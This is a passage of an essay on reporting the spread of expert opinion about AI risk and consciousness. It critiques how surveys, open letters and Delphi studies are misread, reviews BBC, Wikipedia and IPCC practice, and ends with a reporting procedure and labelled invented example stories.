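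In the 2023 article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin objects that the plane in the comparison doesn't exist. Nobody knew how to build the superintelligent AI in question, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the dangers of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to treat the estimates as rough, though it has lost some force as AI has become far more capable. But it gives us little reason to worry less, because the Wright brothers couldn't have promised that jumbo jets would be safe either.

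Tegmark compared AI to an asteroid instead, asking readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave the asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. But astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, and their estimates should converge as the measurements improve. If half of them said at least 10 percent and a quarter said zero, people would suspect an arithmetic error. Such disagreement is normal among AI researchers because they have no comparable measurements to work from.

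Tegmark also complains in the essay that most AI researchers hardly mention superintelligence, and that denial of it is common even among experts. This is consistent with the survey, since a person can put a risk at 10 percent and never bring it up. But he cites researchers as authorities when their answers are alarming, and attributes their apparent calm to cognitive biases.

### The 4 percent response rate

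Sundin mainly objects that the question behind the slogan "had a response rate of four percent". The survey went to 4,271 people, and 162 of them (3.8 percent) answered the question about losing control. Both counts are correct, but dividing one by the other doesn't give a response rate.

AI Impacts randomly chose which respondents would see each question so that it could ask more questions without making the survey longer. Sundin's method counts people who never saw the question as if they had skipped it. By that method, randomly giving each person one of two questions could halve the response rate.

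A random draw can't cause non-response bias, because nobody chose not to answer. The response rate was therefore 17 percent for the survey, or at least 13 percent counting only people who answered the broad question. Non-response bias could still be a problem at 17 percent, but it would affect every question in the same way.

Having only 162 answers makes the result less precise. When half of a random sample that size gives a certain answer, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the share of all respondents who would have said at least 10 percent could plausibly have been anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. The broad question had 559 answers, a margin of about 4 points and nearly the same result, so the small sample can't have produced the "half".

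Some of Sundin's other points are better. Harari and his co-authors did give the wrong number of respondents for the question. People who repeated the slogan also tended to use the question about control, whose median was twice as high as the other two. Sundin says they left out the hopeful answers too, and offers the parody headline "AI researchers: 50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" The 50 percent is the sum of the mean probabilities for "extremely good" and "on balance good" outcomes, and most of it comes from "on balance good."

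Sundin's article is about a misleading statistic, but its summary has a similar problem. He states as fact that twice as many respondents "believed in a good outcome than a bad one". This appears to compare the 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 percent chance with the 50 who did so for an extremely bad one. At least 399 of the 559 respondents did neither, and the comparison leaves them out.

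### Five percent of what?

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a median of 5 percent to mean that only around 5 percent of experts are worried. The 5 percent is the median respondent's estimate of the risk, so at least half of respondents gave 5 percent or more. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more.

News reports about the 2023 survey show how a reader could confuse the share of researchers who hold a view with the probability they assign to a risk. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* presented the median answer as a shared opinion. It reported that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance", but the majority had answered *at least* 5 percent, and many of them had answered much more. The next sentence switches from a probability to a share of respondents, saying that nearly 58 percent "agreed that AI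 could trigger catastrophic consequences".

Gizmodo made a different error about the same survey. It reported that roughly half of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones "give a non-zero possibility of human extinction". In the survey, nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Gizmodo's version implies that the rest answered zero, but the rest would include anyone who answered between 1 and 4 percent.

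These mistakes make researchers sound less worried than they are, while the slogan makes them sound more certain that extinction is the danger. Both errors start with the same survey, and a writer can make them without being dishonest, by cutting "at least" or "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to save space.

### Signatures without a denominator

Unlike a survey, which records how many people were asked, an open letter usually shows only how many people signed, because nobody counts those who saw it and declined. The letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience is an example.

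| Text | What it asked signatories to endorse | Who signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Petition, from 1998 | The United States should reject the Kyoto climate agreement, and there is no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic heating | Americans with science degrees | More than 31,000 |
| Statement on AI extinction risk, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | AI scientists and other public figures | Hundreds |
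| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171 |

The Oregon Petition has the most signatures, but its pool of eligible signers is probably the least useful for measuring expert dissent. A bachelor's degree was enough to qualify, and the eligible subjects included engineering and medicine. If only ten million Americans had such degrees, 31,000 signatures would be 0.3 percent of them. The petition is therefore no evidence of a large split among scientists, let alone among climate scientists. It also doesn't show that the other 99.7 percent disagreed, since most of them had presumably never seen it.

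The petition's claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Signatories agreed that there was no convincing evidence of "catastrophic heating", now or in the foreseeable future. An engineer who accepted that people were warming the planet, but expected the damage to be modest, could have signed. According to a headline that spread widely on social media in 2016, tens of thousands of scientists had declared climate change a hoax. But the signatories with degrees were not all scientists, and the headline omitted the word "catastrophic".

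The 2023 statement is one sentence long. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't propose a pause, a law or any other specific government action. It also gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it, reasoning that this amounts to eight million expected deaths.

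*Existential Risk?*, a letter published in a newsletter the following week, summarised the news as "Prominent computer scientists fear that AI could trigger human extinction". That reasonably describes many signatories, but "fear" suggests a stronger feeling than the statement requires. In Undark's 2024 podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Brooke Borel read the statement aloud and Anna Rothschild replied that it "just couldn't be more terrifying". Borel then introduced two experts with opposing opinions, starting with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20 percent and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70 percent. A listener could easily mistake these figures for part of the statement, which contains no probabilities.

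*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this. Someone who wants AI to develop at full speed today, but also wants to be able to slow it later, could sign it. A headline saying that 1,171 AI employees want to slow down would therefore go beyond the text.

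Some signatories do want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was more restrained and signed partly to establish common knowledge about "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A reporter could quote either of them as if he spoke for all the signatories. But only 76 signatories, about 6 percent, left comments, and people with strong feelings are probably more likely to leave one.

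The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so nobody can dismiss the letter as the work of outsiders who don't understand the technology. But the share of employees it represents depends on whom one counts. If 5,000 people at these companies work on frontier models (an invented figure), 1,171 signatures would be 23 percent of them. If everyone on the payroll counts, including Google's advertising sales staff, the total would be well over 100,000 and the share around 1 percent or less. The signatures are also not fully independent, because signing takes less courage after the chief executive has signed, and some employees may have found it awkward not to.

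After Jacob Coxon resigned that September, a supporter wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Axios reported. The July letter's 1,171 signatures can't show how many AI employees share that belief, because the letter doesn't mention extinction or anyone dying.

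## How to report a spread of expert opinion

An editor who has found a dissenting expert has to decide how much space to give them. The usual answer is to give each view space in proportion to the number of experts who hold it. Readers tend to take space as a sign of support, so if a view held by one expert in a hundred fills half the article, they will probably think it is much more widely held than it is.

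Writers can't literally give each view space in proportion to its support among experts. A view held by one percent of experts would get six words in a 600-word article, which is enough to report that an expert disagrees but not enough for readers to judge whether the expert has a point.

### What dissent is good for

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a minority opinion may be true or contain part of the truth that the majority has missed. He thought even a false opinion was worth hearing, because people who never hear their own view challenged forget the reasons for it. Mill also wanted people to hear opinions from those who hold them, which is a good reason to quote dissenters directly instead of letting an opponent summarise them.

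The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that scientists often can't see their own assumptions, so a field becomes objective through criticism from people who don't share them. This works only if colleagues respond to the criticism. Colleagues may never read a quotation in a newspaper, so Longino's argument supports giving dissenters room in journals more than in the news.

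Dissenters are sometimes right. The Scientific American opinion piece *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point* gives the example of John Yudkin, who argued in a 1972 book that sugar, not fat, was the main cause of rising obesity. Other nutritionists marginalised him, but they now widely accept that sugar plays a central role. However, people write about the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget most of the others, so Yudkin's case doesn't show how often a dissenter is worth believing.

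A small chance of catastrophe can also justify a lot of attention, even if most experts dismiss it. Suppose 19 of 20 engineers say there is no chance that a dam will collapse this year, and one puts the chance at 10 percent. Someone who trusts them all equally should put it at 0.5 percent. If a collapse would kill all 10,000 people who live below the dam, that is 50 expected deaths, and those residents would want to hear the twentieth engineer's reasons in detail.

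If editors give dissenters more space for warning of greater harm, anyone can get more space by predicting a bigger disaster. Andrew Wakefield warned of a serious harm from the MMR vaccine, and parents who acted on his warning exposed their children to measles. An editor therefore has to consider the harm a false alarm could do and whether the dissenter has good reasons.

### Can editors pick out harmful dissent?

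In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann accept that companies and think tanks have funded dissenting research to create doubt and delay regulation. But they still call it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. One danger is that if experts who disagree can't say so, the field will look unanimous whether or not it is, and the public will have less reason to trust its consensus.

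Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some dissent impedes science. They are especially concerned with who bears the risk of a mistake. If a regulator bans a safe product, its producer loses money, but if the regulator allows a harmful one, the public suffers. Dissenters who demand near-certainty before any ban therefore protect the producer and leave the public to bear the risk.

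Other philosophers have proposed different tests. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that dissent does this kind of harm when somebody produces skewed science and spreads it effectively to the public. In its view, a hidden agenda and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient. Miller names three conditions for inappropriate dissent: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and it uses standards of evidence outside the accepted range.

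Miller's conditions are hard to apply to AI. Some experts want proof that AI is dangerous before governments restrict it, and others want proof that it is safe before companies release it. Both demands put the risk of error on somebody, and there is no accepted range of evidence about extinction or machine consciousness for judging which demand is unreasonable. Editors who used the conditions to exclude people would mostly exclude those they disagreed with.

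Most of these arguments are about how much space to give dissenters. Mill, Longino and the dam example provide reasons to give a dissenter more than a proportional share, and de Melo-Martín and Intemann provide a reason not to exclude dissenters. Biddle and Leuschner's argument could justify giving some dissenters less space. None of these arguments justifies misleading readers about how many experts agree. An article can spend 90 percent of its words on the twentieth engineer, as long as it mentions the other 19.

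### Fourteen years of BBC guidance

The BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) included an assessment by the geneticist Steve Jones. He praised most of the coverage but thought the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality rules too rigidly, citing its treatment of claims about the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change. The Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, agreed that programme makers should make "no attempt to give equal weight to opinion and to evidence", but added that this didn't mean excluding critics.

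By 2014, nearly 200 senior BBC staff had attended workshops on giving views "due weight". The BBC Trust (2014) asked programme makers to try to establish where scientific agreement lies and "make that clear to audiences". Programme makers can follow this accuracy rule however long a dissenter speaks.

The BBC's record under these rules was uneven. In 2012 the Trust reported "significant progress" and gave the example of a *Newsnight* item on primate research, for which the science editor had suggested a discussion between two scientific perspectives instead of the usual "pro" and "anti". The next day, Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012) listed four lapses in climate coverage from the previous six months. In one, *Newsnight* followed a good report on Arctic ice with a debate between two politicians, who had apparently come to discuss policy but ended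 up arguing about the science.

Jones more bluntly accused BBC News of failing to act on his findings, according to *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management* (Ponsford, 2014). In August 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson made false claims about climate change on Radio 4, and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom later ruled that the presenter had not challenged them enough.

*BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018) includes parts of a four-page guide that the BBC sent its journalists in September 2018. In the guide, the BBC admits that it gets coverage of climate change "wrong too often". It tells journalists that they don't need a climate change denier for balance, just as they don't need someone to deny last Saturday's football score, because "the referee has spoken". But they can include sceptics in debates about how fast the climate will change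 or what governments should do. They should tell the audience which organisation a guest represents, potentially who funds it, and whether the guest has scientific authority.

The advice about guests' affiliations would work just as well for AI, but the football comparison wouldn't. Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and no one has the authority to settle questions about consciousness.

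Seven years of reviews and workshops didn't prevent lapses, but we would need to count lapses in programmes from before and after, not just cite a few examples, to know whether they became rarer. The BBC's 2025 guidelines describe impartiality as a matter of "good judgement" instead of a "mathematical formula", according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. This avoids the six-word problem, but audiences can't easily check a programme's judgement unless the programme also states how expert opinion is divided.

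### Wikipedia's due weight

Wikipedia's volunteer editors are supposed to cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and to leave the views of tiny minorities out of general articles. A minority view can still have its own article if that article makes clear what the majority thinks. The policy has also allowed editors to write "most people think" only if at least one published survey supports it, a rule newspapers could usefully copy.

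The weakness of this rule is that a view can be prominent in published sources without having much support among experts. If reporters quote dissenters too often, an editor who relies on newspapers will repeat their mistake.

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes and Population Loss*, a study of the English Wikipedia, describes how the site went from a dubious source to an increasingly reliable one. The rules were ambiguous, and early disputes over how to interpret them discouraged some editors and encouraged others. Over time, editors who supported fringe content left or lost their places. The improvement therefore depended on who interpreted the rules as well as on the rules themselves, and a newsroom that adopted the same rules might get quite different results.

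### Words and ranges

The IPCC's authors use *calibrated language*, in which ordinary words have fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100 percent |
| Very likely | 90–100 percent |
| Likely | 66–100 percent |
| About as likely as not | 33–66 percent |
| Unlikely | 0–33 percent |
| Very unlikely | 0–10 percent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1 percent |

The IPCC's likelihood terms, such as "very likely", describe how probable a claim is, not how many scientists believe it. A reporter who turns "very likely" into "nine in ten scientists agree" confuses the two, as did those who took a 5 percent risk to mean 5 percent of researchers. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding separately, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree.

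*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that report authors reach their conclusions by discussion, not voting. Where they can't agree, they can describe alternative interpretations. Bommasani also reports the criticism that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes and may play down extreme ones. This would be a serious problem for AI, since experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

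Calibrated words work only if readers know the scale, and people differ considerably in what they take "likely" to mean. Numbers avoid that problem, but many scientists and journalists fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, for example, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

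When the four experiments were pooled, a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 (Cohen's *d*) and had no reliable effect on trust in its source. The explicit statement in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21, perhaps because "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess how big the error might be. Calling a number "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make people see the number as uncertain.

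A fifth experiment used a real article on the BBC News website. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9 percent, but trusted it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result from a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

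These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to print a spread of expert estimates, but they concern uncertainty about figures such as unemployment, which has a true value that statisticians can measure fairly well. A reader who learns that experts' estimates of extinction risk run from 0 to 95 percent may reasonably conclude that nobody knows. No study has shown that readers would keep their trust equally well in that case.

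### Asking 272 experts three times

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, run between September and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds.

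The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. On average, they gave "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or designing weapons, a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, the figure fell to 12 percent. Without further precautions, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

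The headline "Experts see a one-in-five chance that AI will kill a million people" would be wrong, because a harm could also count as catastrophic if it caused a financial loss of more than $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. A reporter also can't combine the probabilities of the 18 risks into one. Adding them would give at least 180 percent, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

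The panel also isn't a sample of AI researchers. Panelists needed experience or publications in AI governance, safety or risk, and rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so they may be more worried than most researchers. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 20 percent completed the survey. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks, so nobody can calculate a response rate for the whole panel.

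Saeri and colleagues defined consensus strictly for ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. At least 90 percent of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent had to equal the median. If seven of ten experts answer 3, two answer 4 and one answers 5, that is a consensus. If one of the seven switches to 4, there is no consensus, because only 60 percent of answers equal the median.

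By this definition, experts agreed on 81 percent of the cases they typically rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". Some of this gap may come from the scale, since experts couldn't give a rating above 5. On severity, they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. A reporter should therefore look at the published data as well as the averages.

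The repeated rounds leave experts better informed, because they have read other people's reasons, but their answers are no longer independent. If a panel moves from wide disagreement to near agreement, a reporter should mention both, because the first round shows what the experts thought before they influenced one another.

Saeri and colleagues handled one gap in their evidence particularly well. They asked experts about the welfare of AI systems, but their scale had no category for harm to an AI, and the experts' comments showed that this confused them. The team left these ratings out of its charts and warned readers not to interpret the low scores as a judgment that AI welfare is unimportant.

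### A consensus from NeurIPS?

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, combines existing evidence instead of polling experts. Ninety-six experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, wrote the 2025 edition, which describes both agreement and disagreement. It reports broad agreement that people should judge openly released AI models by their *marginal* risk, meaning how much the release adds to what people could already do, but experts still disagree about how large that risk is. This kind of summary is valuable because readers learn what the dispute is about, but they don't learn how many experts are on each side.

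Bommasani argues that there is no proper way to form a scientific consensus on AI policy, and that the NeurIPS conference should provide one. He proposes a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He suggests starting with technical questions that policymakers need answered, such as which tests of AI models can be trusted and whether laws should apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

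Bommasani expects the objections that policy isn't the conference's job and that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers the second by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. This argument is plausible for questions about testing but less persuasive for extinction, because AI researchers lack the decades of measurements that were climate scientists' main advantage.

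The Conversation's *Forcing consensus is bad for science and society* objects to consensus statements in general, because false unanimity hides dissent that matters for policy. A NeurIPS statement could do that, especially since the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry. The surveys would be less likely to, because they would record disagreement instead of trying to resolve it. They would be the most useful part for reporters if the organisers published the questions, the response rate and every answer. Even then, they would show only what machine-learning researchers think, so a story about consciousness would also need philosophers and neuroscientists.

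### A procedure for reporters

An accurate report of expert opinion has to prevent the mistakes readers are likely to make when they see a quotation without context. A reporter can do this in eight steps.

1. Name the group of experts. "Published AI researchers" and "people at an AI safety summit" can give very different answers.
2. Give the question as the experts saw it, including any deadline or assumption.
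3. Give the date of the answers, which may be years before the date of publication.
4. Say how many people answered and what share of those invited they were.
5. Give the middle answer and the spread. For the ten invented experts at the start, "the median was 5 percent, and the middle six answers ran from 1 to 10" would be enough.
6. Ask the quoted expert the same question, and say where the answer falls.
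7. Give the expert's main reason, the main reason on the other side, and anything the expert stands to gain.
8. If nobody has surveyed the right group on the right question, say so, and don't write "most experts" or "few experts".

The sixth step, asking experts what probability and time frame they have in mind, is easy to skip. An expert who says that AI will "probably" destroy humanity may be thinking of the next century, while a survey asked about the next decade. The reporter can call the expert to find out, and if the expert won't give a number, the reporter can say so. An expert's interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't make it false.

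### Three stories, before and after

The people and companies in these stories are invented, but the survey figures are real. The first story is about existential risk.

> Marta Quill, a leading researcher who resigned from an AI company last month, has warned that AI will probably wipe out humanity. She puts the chance at 70 percent.

Most readers would want to know whether other researchers agree.

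> Marta Quill resigned from an AI company last month and now works for a group that campaigns to pause AI development. She sees a 70 percent chance that AI will turn out extremely badly for humanity, for example by causing extinction. She says companies can't reliably tell what goals their systems have learned. In an October 2023 survey, 2,704 published AI researchers answered the same question, and their median estimate was 5 percent. They were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people. Forty-two percent of them said less than 5 percent, and 38 percent said at least 10. About 15 percent of those invited took part. Researchers who are less worried often argue that AI will improve gradually enough for people to fix its faults.

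Quill still comes first and still explains her estimate. Readers can see that serious concern is not unusual, even though her estimate is. An editor short of space could keep one sentence: "Quill's estimate is far above the median of 5 percent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, though 38 percent of them gave an estimate of at least 10 percent."

The second story, about consciousness, quotes a sceptic.

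> Chatbots will never be conscious, scientists say. "A recipe can't taste the soup," said the neuroscientist Tomas Ferrand.

The "scientists" are one man, and no survey in the story shows what his colleagues think.

> The neuroscientist Tomas Ferrand, a paid adviser to a company that sells chatbots, says computers will never be conscious, because he thinks feelings depend on the chemistry of living cells. Others think that what matters is how a system's parts work together, whatever they are made of. This newspaper found no recent survey of neuroscientists on the question. In May 2024, 582 AI researchers answered a survey, about 6 percent of those invited. Their median estimate of the chance that any AI system was already conscious was 1 percent. Among those who estimated the chance of a conscious AI by 2100, the median was 70 percent.

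Ferrand's doubt about present chatbots is close to the typical AI researcher's view, but his claim of "never" is far from it. The original story made these look like one opinion, and the correction separates them. It also doesn't treat AI researchers' views as a substitute for neuroscientists' views.

The third story is about what AI can do, and there is no survey to cite.

> AI will replace the pharmacists who check hospital prescriptions within a year, according to experts. Northlight's software is already "better than any human", said its chief executive, Priya Nand.

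A reporter can still correct it.

> Priya Nand, whose company Northlight sells software that checks hospital prescriptions, predicts that within a year the software will replace the pharmacists who do this work. In a test that Northlight ran in March, the software caught 94 of 100 dangerous prescriptions and pharmacists caught 91. Two hospital pharmacists who read the results said the test left out patients taking several drugs at once, whose prescriptions are the hardest to check. This newspaper found no survey of pharmacists or AI researchers about Nand's prediction, so it can't say how many agree. Nand said she would accept that she was wrong if Northlight's customers still employed pharmacists to check prescriptions next December.

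The test results are more informative here than a survey would have been, though a gap of three prescriptions could easily be chance. The two pharmacists can't show what their profession thinks either, but readers can see that there are only two of them and judge their criticism.

No experiment has tested corrections like these on readers. Koehler's participants underestimated agreement even when they saw the exact figures, so the corrections will probably reduce the false impression without removing it.

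### Counting and weighing

Someone could object that we should judge Quill's estimate by her argument for it rather than by counting the experts who share it, because whether other experts agree or disagree with her doesn't change how good the argument is.

Sometimes a reporter doesn't need to count expert opinions. Nobody has to survey mathematicians to find out whether a computer-checked proof is correct. A count can also be badly misleading, as in Greenberg's study of the muscle disease, where nearly every paper supported a claim that most of the relevant experiments contradicted.

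A reporter who begins a story with "a leading researcher has warned" is already asking readers to trust an authority. It would be odd to use Quill's job title as evidence and then object to evidence about the views of other people with the same title. A reporter who wants readers to consider only the argument can leave out the title, if the argument is convincing without it.

Few readers can check a technical argument, and a reporter can be as selective with arguments as with experts, by pairing one side's best argument with the other side's worst. A count of how many experts hold each view gives readers some idea of which arguments persuade people better able to judge them. The count is weak evidence when those experts haven't heard the arguments, and most surveys don't ask whether they have. Bommasani's proposed debates would help, since surveys before and after them would show how many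 researchers changed their minds after hearing both sides.

The objection is strongest against an article that gives only the count. Readers told just that "only a few experts agree with Quill" may ignore her without hearing why she is worried, so the procedure includes giving the reasons on both sides. A reporter who thinks the lone dissenter has the better argument can say so and spend the whole article on it, as long as one sentence tells readers how many of her colleagues remain unconvinced.
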